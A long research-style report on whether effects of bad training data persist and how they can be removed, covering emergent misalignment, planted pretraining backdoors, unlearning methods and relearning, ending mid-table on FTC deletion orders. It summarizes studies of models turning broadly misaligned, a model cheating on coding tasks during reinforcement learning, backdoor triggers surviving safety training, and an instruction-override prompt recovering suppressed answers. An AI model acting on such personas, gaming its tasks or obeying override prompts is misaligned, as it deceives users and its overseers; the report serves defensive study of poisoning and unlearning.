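After training on planted examples that each appeared 20 times, the speech model reached an exposure of 14, which puts a planted example in the top 1 in 16,384. Over the next 10,000 steps without those examples, exposure fell to 5.6, or about 1 in 49. After another 40,000 steps it was about 2, slightly above the level for examples the model had never seen. A language model with 110 million weights, which is small by today's standards, returned to the level expected from guessing within 10,000 steps.

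Despite these results, the examples may still affect the model. In one test on a small model, an attacker who knew the exact order of the training data and could simulate the whole training run was right 97 per cent of the time, even long after the model had last trained on the examples. Without that knowledge, the randomness of training hides the remaining effect.

Jagielski and colleagues also constructed a case in which the effect never fades. A clustering algorithm had to sort three groups of points into two clusters, so it had to merge the middle group with one of its neighbours. A single outlier could determine which neighbour, and the grouping then stayed the same however much data arrived later.

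A model can also keep a behaviour after traces of the examples that taught it have disappeared. For example, a model may still favour the same applicants even when an attacker cannot tell which biased hiring decisions it was trained on.

### How insecure code made a model harmful in general

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. About 20 per cent of the model's answers to a set of test questions were misaligned.

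In a control test, the users in the training examples requested insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. The code in the examples had the same flaws, but the trained model's answers to the standard questions stayed almost entirely harmless. The flaws alone therefore do not explain the change. It seems to matter whether the examples suggest an assistant with bad intentions.

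Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as training on insecure code. They then used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations down into 2.1 million separate features. They picked out the features that had become more active after the bad training, and strengthened or weakened each one to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

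Ten features had the strongest effect. The researchers named the strongest one "toxic persona" because in ordinary text it responds most to quotes from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Fine-tuning that rewards insecure code can strengthen a malicious character, since this makes such code more likely. The model then also starts to give the harmful answers about medicine or politics that such a character would give. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. When they searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

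### How good examples reversed it

If bad examples mainly strengthen a character the model already had, a few good examples might weaken it again. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 answers containing insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct answers. After 35 steps with four examples each, training on secure code had reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced them to 0.5 per cent.

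The repair was incomplete. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Unrelated good data mostly stopped the behaviour from spreading to other topics, but did less to correct the flaw that the bad data had taught directly.

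Rolling back to an early checkpoint may be an easier remedy, if the operator saved one. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models learned to write the insecure code before they became misaligned more broadly. A model whose training stopped at step 8 instead of step 40 did the task just as well and stayed aligned on unrelated questions.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the repair holds when bad data returns. The researchers trained the open model Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first the results looked excellent. About 40 safe examples were enough to repair the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

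However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. The difference in length apparently explained much of the original result. They studied mainly one model and one kind of advice, but the result suggests a risk for any operator who relies on periodic retraining with clean data. A repair may depend on a superficial difference between the clean and the bad examples and may not protect the model from the next bad batch.

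### Behaviour that remains in certain contexts

Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers 65 per cent of the time when the questions resembled coding tasks, and 20 per cent of the time otherwise. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether clean data removes the behaviour in that context too. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. They then asked it eight questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

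After 10,000 clean examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the formatting instruction, 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate for the plain questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

That is roughly 10 bad answers out of 2,400, concentrated in two of the eight questions. The clean data had therefore removed nearly all of the behaviour, even in the coding context. But a rate this low can still matter in a widely used product. At that rate, a million coding requests a day would produce about 4,100 misaligned answers, while a safety test with ordinary questions would find almost nothing.

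Clean data worked much less well when the researchers mixed it with the bad data instead of adding it afterwards. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent harmless chat again seemed safe on the plain questions, but 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned with the formatting instruction. An operator who adds good data to an archive without deleting the bad creates this kind of mixture.

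The trigger does not have to be technical. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user said they were bored on a road trip, the model never gave a misaligned answer. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, it gave one 8.7 per cent of the time.

The researchers suggest that a model learns two tendencies from bad examples, one general and one tied to features of those examples, such as code templates or fish. Ordinary chat contradicts the general tendency, but it contains few code templates, so training on it does less to weaken the tendency tied to them.

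They also describe a more realistic case from Anthropic in 2025, in which much more of the behaviour survived. A model had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and had become misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent.

### Patterns planted in pretraining

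Emergent misalignment came from a short round of fine-tuning. A pattern from pretraining might be harder to remove, because the later training that turns a language model into an assistant uses far less data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues ran the first experiments on this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, and planted documents that made up 0.1 per cent of the text. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of helpful and safe answers, and applied direct preference optimisation on the same data.

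They planted four behaviours in separate models. Three needed a trigger phrase, while the fourth could affect anyone who asked about the topic.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger needed | Result after clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating a private prompt | Yes | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
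| Favouring a chosen product or false fact | No | Persisted |

One of the false facts was that California is larger than Texas. The gibberish backdoor persisted even when the planted text made up only 0.001 per cent of the total, or about a million tokens. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as coherently as clean ones, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

The reason the third behaviour disappeared is less clear. The clean data included safe answers to harmful requests, which directly contradicted what the planted documents taught. But Zhang and colleagues also suspect that their models, which had much less pretraining than the full version of the same model family, were too weak to learn the behaviour properly. The trigger still affected the models, often making their answers incoherent.

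Evan Hubinger and colleagues had reported earlier in 2024 that backdoors could survive safety training. They planted the backdoors after pretraining by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which gives an attacker much more control than posting documents on the web.

Later work extended the question to agents, where a backdoor could do worse than produce strange text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that the earlier studies tested only what chatbots write. It examines whether text planted in pretraining data can make an agent carry out an action the attacker chose, even after all of the agent's later training.

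Longer clean training can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues, who found that 250 documents were enough to plant one, tested this on a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights, which they taught to switch from English to German after a trigger. They planted the backdoor in three ways, varying how often the poisoned examples appeared and how densely they were packed, and each version worked nearly every time. They then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it.

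*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026) models this weakening as the loss of a fixed proportion of the remaining effect with each clean step. At a loss of 0.1 per cent per step, about 18 per cent of the effect would be left after 1,700 steps. Real backdoors do not seem to follow this rule. If they weakened at constant rates, one that weakened faster at first would stay weaker. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, one version weakened faster than another at first but was more reliable after 3,000 steps. An operator therefore cannot tell from an early drop how much clean training will be enough.

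### Damage from the start of training

Bad data can also do lasting harm by preventing a model from learning something useful. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures blurred by shrinking them from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again. After a certain number of epochs, or passes through the data, they switched to sharp pictures and trained for another 160 epochs. For comparison, they trained another network for 160 epochs on sharp pictures alone.

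If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one trained only on sharp pictures, and its final error rate was up to three times as high. The researchers also blurred the pictures for just 40 epochs at different points in training. This did the most damage early, when the network was improving fastest, and little or none later.

The network recovered fully from other defects in its early training, such as upside-down pictures or systematically swapped labels. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less harm than blurring them, because the network learned nothing about real pictures from the noise but learned from the blurred ones that real pictures contain no fine detail.

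Achille and colleagues traced the damage using Fisher information, the measure of a weight's importance that selective synaptic dampening also uses. In a network trained on sharp pictures, the middle layers became the most important, whereas training on blurred pictures concentrated importance in the top layer. If the pictures became sharp early enough, the network reorganised itself, but after a longer period of blur the balance between the layers hardly changed.

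*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) later found such periods in much simpler networks, whose layers only multiply and add. These results come from small models, so they do not show how long the sensitive period lasts in a large language model. But they suggest that if a factory's camera was out of focus for the first months of a project, correcting the focus and training the same model further may not be enough, while starting again from fresh weights would avoid the problem.

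### Resetting the weights and keeping the data

Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried keeping the stored data and periodically erasing part of what the model has learned, which is the opposite of a purge. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied programs that learn to play games or control simulated robots by trial and error. Such a program saves its experiences in a replay buffer and trains on them many times. It can fit its first experiences so closely that it stops learning from later ones, a problem the researchers call primacy bias.

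In one experiment, a program controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 data points and trained on them 100,000 times before continuing normally. It had still not recovered after almost a million new data points.

In another test, a program performed badly because it trained too often on each experience. When the researchers gave its replay buffer, which held its stored experiences, to a new program with fresh weights, the new program improved rapidly. The first program had collected adequate data but could no longer learn from it.

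The remedy was to reset the last few layers of the network to random weights at regular intervals, or the whole network if it was small. On 26 Atari games, resets raised a typical score from 0.380 to 0.478, where 1 is human level. Two programs for controlling simulated robots improved from 501 to 656 points and from 569 to 762. Performance dropped after each reset but often recovered within a few thousand steps, because the program could still train on everything in the buffer. When the researchers emptied the buffer as well, the program had to learn almost from scratch.

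Resetting layers helps a network whose weights have stopped adapting, which deleting data cannot do. But a reset leaves bad data in the buffer, so the new layers will train on any planted examples there, and any layers that were not reset will keep what they learned before. Deleting the bad records and then resetting the whole network amounts to retraining it from scratch.

### Which patterns fade and which persist

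Training on clean data works best when the data covers the situations where a bad pattern appears and contradicts the pattern there. Clean data does this for scattered labelling errors. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, cites a study in which fine-tuning quickly erased noisy examples, such as mislabelled ones, but erased unusual examples slowly. Clean data usually doesn't contradict a backdoor in this way, and new data from the same employer may not contradict biased decisions either.

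Repetition makes a pattern last longer. In Jagielski and colleagues' image model, an attacker's precision on examples that had appeared ten times took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70 per cent. On examples that had appeared once, it was already below 70 per cent after 200 steps.

How quickly a model forgets an example also depends on the size of the training steps, as in the single-weight example. When Jagielski and colleagues cut the step size to a tenth partway through training, examples from just before the cut faded much more slowly than those from just after it. Developers commonly use smaller steps for fine-tuning than for most of pretraining, which may help patterns from pretraining survive.

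If an operator knows what the bad data looked like, they can make further training more likely to work by writing correct examples in the same form, such as secure answers to the same coding requests. They should first delete the bad records, so that the next round does not bring the pattern back, and train on the correct examples last. None of this is possible for a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows. If bad data stopped the model from learning basic features early on, more training may not help at all.

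It is hard to check whether further training on clean data has worked, because ordinary tests can miss lingering effects of the bad data. Looking inside the model may help. Wang and colleagues found that the "toxic persona" feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0 per cent on their test for misalignment. But they identified that feature by starting from a behaviour they already knew about, so the same check could miss an unfamiliar one.

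## Can a learned pattern be removed without retraining?

Further training on clean data leaves a bad pattern in place if nothing in that data contradicts it. Approximate unlearning also adjusts the existing weights, but it uses the bad examples, either to calculate what the weights would have been without them or to push the model away from them. For simple models, researchers can prove that the result is close to a model retrained without the bad examples. The usual methods for large neural networks lack such a proof and often fail thorough tests.

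### Calculating the weights without a record

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, worked mainly with linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add up the results. Training finds the weights *w*\* at which the total loss is lowest. At that point, the pulls of all the records on the weights cancel out. Deleting a record removes its pull, so the lowest point moves, and a Newton step estimates where it goes:

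*w*⁻ = *w*\* + *H*⁻¹Δ.

Here Δ is the gradient of the deleted record's loss at *w*\*, and *H* is the Hessian, or curvature, of the total loss on the remaining records.

In the temperature example, nine readings of 10 degrees and a false one of 110 averaged 20. If the loss is half the squared distance from each reading, Δ is 20 − 110 = −90. Each remaining reading adds 1 to *H*, so *H* is 9. The step is −90/9 = −10, which moves the average from 20 to the correct value of 10. The influence estimate was −9 because it used the curvature of all ten readings.

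The step is exact here because the loss is a parabola, and the same is true of ordinary linear regression. For logistic regression, a standard way to classify things into two groups, it leaves a small error. Guo and colleagues proved that the gradient left over after one removal is at most

4*γC*² / (*λ*²(*n* − 1)),

where *n* is the number of records, *λ* the strength of a penalty on large weights, *C* the steepest slope of any record's loss and *γ* a limit on how fast the curvature changes. More records or a stronger penalty therefore make the error smaller.

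Even a tiny error in removing a record can reveal that it was in the training data. Suppose one weight is zero unless a certain record was used in training. If the Newton step leaves that weight at 0.001, anyone who inspects the model can tell the record was there. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random term to the loss when they first train the model, which shifts the weights enough to hide the errors left by later removals.

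They call the resulting guarantee certified removal. It limits how much the model can differ from a retrained one, in the same way as the guarantee for *Rewind-to-Delete*. In several of their tests *ε* was 1, so the chance of ending up with any given set of weights could differ from the chance under retraining by a factor of up to about 2.7, apart from the small allowance *δ*.

The proof requires a convex loss, meaning one that is bowl-shaped with no separate dips. Deep networks do not have convex losses, so the proof does not cover them. Training must also include both the penalty and the noise, which means an operator has to plan for removals in advance. The noise can hide only a limited total error, so the operator keeps a running total of the error and retrains from scratch when it passes the limit.

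In a test on photographs of scenes, the researchers accepted a drop in accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent, which allowed more than 10,000 removals before the model had to be retrained. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training. But the classifier used features from a network that others had trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and the guarantee does not cover those pictures.

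Certified removal also works better for scattered requests than for a large purge. The bound on the error grows roughly with the square of the number of records removed in one step, so removing a batch of 100 could use up 10,000 times as much of the error limit as removing a single record. Removing them one at a time would use about 100 times as much. Unusual records, which may include planted ones, also use up more of the limit. In a test with handwritten digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s were the hardest to remove.

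A second Newton step can make the estimate much more accurate. According to *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025), the error for a fixed number of deletions shrinks like 1/√*p* after one step and like 1/*p*^1.5 after two, where *p* is the number of weights and the dataset grows along with it. With 100 times as many weights, the error would be 10 times smaller after one step and 1,000 times smaller after two.

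### Pushing the model away from the bad examples

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, the data the model should unlearn. Used alone, it can ruin a model because the loss has no upper limit, so the weights keep changing. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, describe the method as notoriously unstable at scale and likely to damage unrelated abilities.

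The usual protection is to keep training on good examples at the same time, by minimising

*L*(retain set) − *L*(forget set).

Neither version guarantees how close the result will be to a retrained model. Suppose a backdoor makes a classifier label any picture with a white patch as an aeroplane. A retrained model would ignore the patch and still recognise a real aeroplane that had one. Gradient ascent could go too far and teach the model that a white patch means anything except an aeroplane.

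Negative preference optimisation reduces this risk by weakening the push as it takes effect. Let *r* be the probability that the model now gives to a bad example, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. From the loss function in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), it follows that the push is

2*r*^*β* / (1 + *r*^*β*)

times as strong as in gradient ascent, where *β* is a setting. At the start *r* is 1 and the two are equally strong. If *β* is 1, the push falls to 18 per cent of full strength once the example has become ten times less likely. Lizzo and Heck report that this makes training more stable, but it does not add a guarantee.

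These methods need the bad examples, which is a problem if the operator has already purged them. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* presents RELOAD, a method that works without them. At the end of training, the operator saves the gradient of the loss on the whole dataset. Later, they compute the gradient on the retained data and subtract it from the saved one, which leaves the gradient on the purged data. RELOAD then takes one step of gradient ascent, randomly reinitializes the weights most closely tied to the purged data, and trains the model on the retained data.

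In one test, the operator removed a random tenth of the CIFAR-100 pictures. RELOAD's accuracy on those pictures was within 0.3 percentage points of a retrained model's, while the closest of the other methods compared differed by about 13 points. RELOAD also removed information about invented people from a language model with 7 billion weights in less than eight minutes, though two other methods scored higher on that task. RELOAD needs a gradient that was saved before anyone knew which data were bad.

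### Scrambling what the model computes

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*, works on a language model's activations. The operator supplies some text on the unwanted subject and some ordinary text. For the unwanted text, training minimises

‖*h*(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖²

for each token *t*, where *h*(*t*) is the model's activation at a chosen layer, *u* is a fixed random direction and *c* sets the distance. The later layers then receive something close to noise and cannot use it to answer. A further term keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values.

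The benchmark, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as lowering scores on the biology questions without greatly reducing general knowledge. But when Xiao and colleagues used RMU to remove dangerous biology knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 65.1 to 45.5.

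RMU does not guarantee that the altered model will behave as a retrained one would. *Position* classifies such methods as obfuscation because they make the model unreliable on chosen inputs. A model trained without any text on a subject would guess from the rest of its training data rather than produce noise whenever the subject came up.

### Eight methods against known poison

Removing the effects of poisoned data should be easiest when the operator has found all of it. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) gave eight approximate unlearning methods the complete set of poisoned examples and up to 10 per cent of the computing used for the original training. No method undid all four kinds of poisoning in the study.

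The researchers used a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 pictures and a version of GPT-2 trained to judge film reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent of the pictures in most tests. The four kinds of poisoning were:

- Indiscriminate: altered pictures that lower accuracy across the board.
- Targeted: slightly altered pictures that make the model misclassify one particular picture.
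- Backdoor: reviews that make GPT-2 give a wrong answer whenever a review contains the word "Disney".
- Gaussian: random noise that does no noticeable harm but leaves a trace the researchers can measure.

Four of the methods do not use the poisoned examples. One continues training on the retain set, another does so with added noise, and a third continues training only the last three layers. The fourth reinitializes those layers and retrains them on the retain set. The others are gradient ascent, a weighted combination of gradient ascent and ordinary training called NegGrad+, selective synaptic dampening, and SCRUB. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on the retain set and differ from them on the forget set.

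The table shows accuracy on clean pictures after indiscriminate poisoning. The methods ran for ten epochs, a tenth of the original training.

| Treatment | 750 poisoned pictures | 1,250 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Continued training on the retain set | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Continued training of the last three layers | 71.2% | 63.8% |
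| Fresh weights in the last three layers | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent or NegGrad+ | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ destroyed the model, leaving it to perform about as well as guessing, which would score 10 per cent. The two methods that changed only the last layers made it worse than no treatment, probably because the earlier layers were still damaged. Continued training came within 3 points of full retraining, but it did little against targeted or Gaussian poisoning.

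SCRUB partly removed the Gaussian trace from GPT-2 but failed against targeted and indiscriminate poisoning of the picture classifier. Gradient ascent had some effect on those two attacks in the classifier but reduced its accuracy by well over 10 points. An operator could not have picked the right method without knowing the kind of attack.

Selective synaptic dampening also failed. In Goel and colleagues' tests, however, it had removed a simple white-patch backdoor when the operator had identified only a tenth of the planted pictures. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute the difference to their attacks, which are harder to undo. They did not run every method against every attack, and their models were small.

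### How random noise reveals a trace

The Gaussian test shows whether a model still carries information about a poisoned picture, even if its behaviour looks normal. The researchers add random noise *ξ* to a picture before training and keep a record of it. After unlearning, they take the clean version of the picture and compute *g*, which lists how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Then they calculate

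*I* = (*g* · *ξ*) / (*s*‖*g*‖),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the noise.

If the model has no trace of the noise, *g* and *ξ* are unrelated, and *I* varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If training on the noisy picture left a trace, the average of *I* shifts away from zero. In one test with 750 poisoned pictures, the average was 0.346 from zero before unlearning and 0.234 after continued training with added noise, so about two thirds of the trace remained.

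A shift of 0.234 is weak evidence about any single picture. An auditor who accepts false alarms on 1 per cent of unaffected pictures would detect only about 1.8 per cent of the poisoned ones. But chance would normally move the average across all 750 by only about 0.04, so the shift is very strong evidence that unlearning had not finished.

A common alternative test checks whether the model's loss on a deleted example is suspiciously low. Most of the eight methods looked successful on this test, although none had fully removed the examples by the Gaussian test. The evaluation of RELOAD relied partly on the same kind of check, so its good results may overstate how much RELOAD removed.

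### Why the methods failed

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on linear models because those have a single best set of weights. The first is that a method with a small budget may run out of steps before it reaches the new best weights. Removing the poisoned pictures moved the best weights much further than removing the same number of random clean pictures did.

The other is the direction in which clean data move the weights. Suppose a model has two weights, and clean data determine only the first. If poisoned examples shifted the second, further training on clean data would adjust only the first, and the shift would remain. In a linear regression test, clean data moved the weights in a direction almost at right angles to the one needed to undo the poison.

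This helps explain why clean data often fail to remove a backdoor. The researchers conclude that a method has to use the poisoned examples to correct the shift. But using them is not enough, since gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB all did so and failed.

### Removing examples and removing a concept

Pawelczyk and colleagues supplied every poisoned example, so removing the examples was the same task as removing what the model had learned from them. The two tasks differ when the operator has only some of the examples. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* proposes the terms "untraining" for removing the effect of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour they represent.

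The paper illustrates this with a model that recognises shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises those circles because many other circles remain in the data, but it no longer recognises the star because few other stars remain. After perfect unlearning, it recognises neither circles nor stars.

Either aim can succeed while the other fails. In the earlier hiring example, retraining without half of the biased decisions removed their effect completely, but the model could still learn the bias from the other half. If a user asks a company to delete her 20 cake recipes and the company removes everything its model knows about baking, the concept is gone, but the model differs from one trained without her recipes, which would still have learned about baking from other people's.

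Removing a concept also requires deciding what the concept includes. *Position* raises the question of whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Retraining with a listed set of records excluded requires no such decision. For this reason, *Position* proposes reserving the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely defined set of data.

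Many concepts, such as cybersecurity, have both good and bad uses. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) built a test from 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples covering 68 such concepts. They trained four language models on both kinds of example, then applied four unlearning methods to the harmful ones.

The trained Llama 3.1 8B model scored 0.69 for reproducing the harmful text and 0.75 for the harmless text, on a scale from 0 to 1. After gradient ascent with protection for the harmless examples, the scores fell to 0.02 and 0.05, so the method had also removed nearly everything it was supposed to protect. Across the methods and models, the treated models were much worse at separating harmful from harmless uses than a model trained on the harmless half alone.

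### Whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden

A language model that no longer gives an answer may still have the information needed to produce it. *Position* lists several ways researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten material, including rephrasing questions, asking them in other languages and training the model a little further. Even quantisation, which rounds the weights so that a model needs fewer resources to run, can bring some of it back.

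Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a test that distinguishes recovering old knowledge from learning it afresh. They apply unlearning to two groups of unwanted facts that share as little information as possible, then train the model on one group and test it on the other. If unlearning had removed the second group, training on the first should not bring it back. Xiao and colleagues report that recovery rates in this test exceeded 88 per cent for leading unlearning methods.

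*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) provides even clearer evidence that a model can keep a skill its outputs no longer show. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean about as well as any method could achieve. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. They got the same result with arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division.

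Xiao and colleagues traced part of the problem to the model's activations. These vary a great deal along a few dominant directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along a long list of minor ones. Unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions, and brief further training often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. Their approximate formula for the share reversed along a direction is

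1 − exp(−*cσ*²*T*),

where *σ*² is the variance along that direction, *T* is the number of training steps and *c* is a constant. By the time training has reversed 95 per cent of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 3 per cent along another with a hundredth of the variance.

Xiao and colleagues note that even fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless tasks can undo unlearning. If an operator suppresses a pattern in March and continues training the same weights in April, the April update could bring the pattern back even if the new data are clean. The operator would have to test for the pattern again after every update.

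### Training a new model on the old one's outputs

Lee and colleagues also trained another model, starting from fresh weights, to copy the English-only model's predictions. It later learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The researchers concluded that copying transfers a model's visible behaviour but not its hidden abilities.

Distillation trains one model to copy another's outputs, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues propose applying an ordinary unlearning method first, then distilling the result into a model with fresh weights. The unlearning step requires examples of the unwanted ability, but the operator does not have to sort the whole training set. In their tests, labelling 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data was enough.

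Starting from fresh weights is expensive, so they also tried a compromise called UNDO, which damages the existing weights and then repairs them by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*,

where *θ* stands for the weights after unlearning, *N* is random noise and *β* sets its size. When *α* is 0 nothing changes, and when *α* and *β* are both 1 the model starts afresh. More damage made the unwanted ability harder to relearn but took more computing to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing.

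Those results come from models with about 100 million weights. On Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, UNDO made the WMDP material harder to relearn but lowered the general knowledge score by 4.88 per cent, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled the model too little to repair it fully, since they used text amounting to only 0.015 per cent of its original training data.

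The result also depends on the model being copied. RMU removed multiplication and division less cleanly than another method, and the model distilled after RMU was also less resistant. Lee and colleagues did not test planted backdoors. Distillation might remove a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows, because ordinary text would give the new model no example of the behaviour to copy, but this has not been shown.

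*DUET* (2026) uses distillation to train a model to behave as if it were always instructed not to discuss a subject. An actual instruction can also stop the model from discussing the subject, but a user may persuade the model to ignore it. In a test with questions about Harry Potter, a prompt telling the model to disregard earlier instructions raised the score for revealing answers from 4.52 to 37.62 when the model relied on an instruction, and from 5.98 to 7.27 when it had been trained with DUET. The test did not include further training, which is a more powerful way to recover hidden knowledge.

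### Making relearning harder

If further training mainly restores the dominant directions, unlearning should last better when it changes the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues' method, minor component unlearning (MCU), ignores the dominant directions when it measures how far the activations have moved, so training has to change the minor ones. They combined it with two existing techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values, and CIR removes the dominant directions from each weight update.

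The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Relearning followed Deeb and Roger's design, in which the model trains on some of the unwanted material and then answers questions about the rest.

| Method | Score after unlearning | Score after relearning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
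| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

Relearning restored about 90 per cent of what RMU had removed, but only 18 per cent of what the full combination, which includes MCU and CIR, had removed. General knowledge declined very little. MCU achieved little without CIR, so the result depends on the combination.

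This is a big improvement over the methods of 2024, but the test shows resistance only to a particular amount of training. The researchers' formula implies that longer training would reverse more of the change, although they argue that some of it would be very hard to undo. The test also does not show that the model matches one trained without the material.

### What unlearning saves, and how an attacker can raise the cost

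The most limited methods save the most computing. A Newton step took about 0.4 per cent of the training time in the test with scene photographs, but its proof covers only simple models. Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed 10 per cent of the original computing and found no method that reliably replaced retraining. UNDO, which came closest to a retrained model's resistance to relearning, saved only 20 to 40 per cent. None of these figures includes the work of testing the result, and testing matters more when there is no proof.

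An attacker can also eliminate most of the computational saving from certified removal. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld consider an attacker who controls several user accounts, contributes slightly altered data, and then asks the operator to delete it. The attacker designs the alterations so that each removal adds as much as possible to the running total of errors, which forces the operator to retrain from scratch much sooner.

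In a test on a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, one choice of settings normally let the operator process 132 deletions before having to retrain. Under attack, that fell to about 8. The model's accuracy was 95.5 per cent with the altered data and 95.4 per cent without it, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the attack. With a stronger penalty on large weights and the same amount of noise, the operator could process 1,640 deletions normally and 512 under attack, but accuracy was about 3 points lower.

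These figures assume that the attacker can see the model and the other users' data. A full retrain takes roughly a thousand times as long as a quick update, so even a partly successful attack would add a lot of computing time. An operator could limit this by collecting deletion requests and retraining on fixed dates, but the data would continue to influence the model until the next retrain.

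## What happens to trained models when data must be deleted by law or is withdrawn?

Most legal requirements to delete data cover only the stored records, but in a few cases regulators have also made companies destroy the models trained on those records.

### Orders that reach the model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, did this in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned it on. But it turned the feature on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union. The company had also promised to delete users' photos if they deactivated their accounts, but allegedly kept them indefinitely.

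Everalbum settled without admitting or denying this. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave it these deadlines, counted from the date of the final order:

| What Everalbum had to delete | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts | 30 days |
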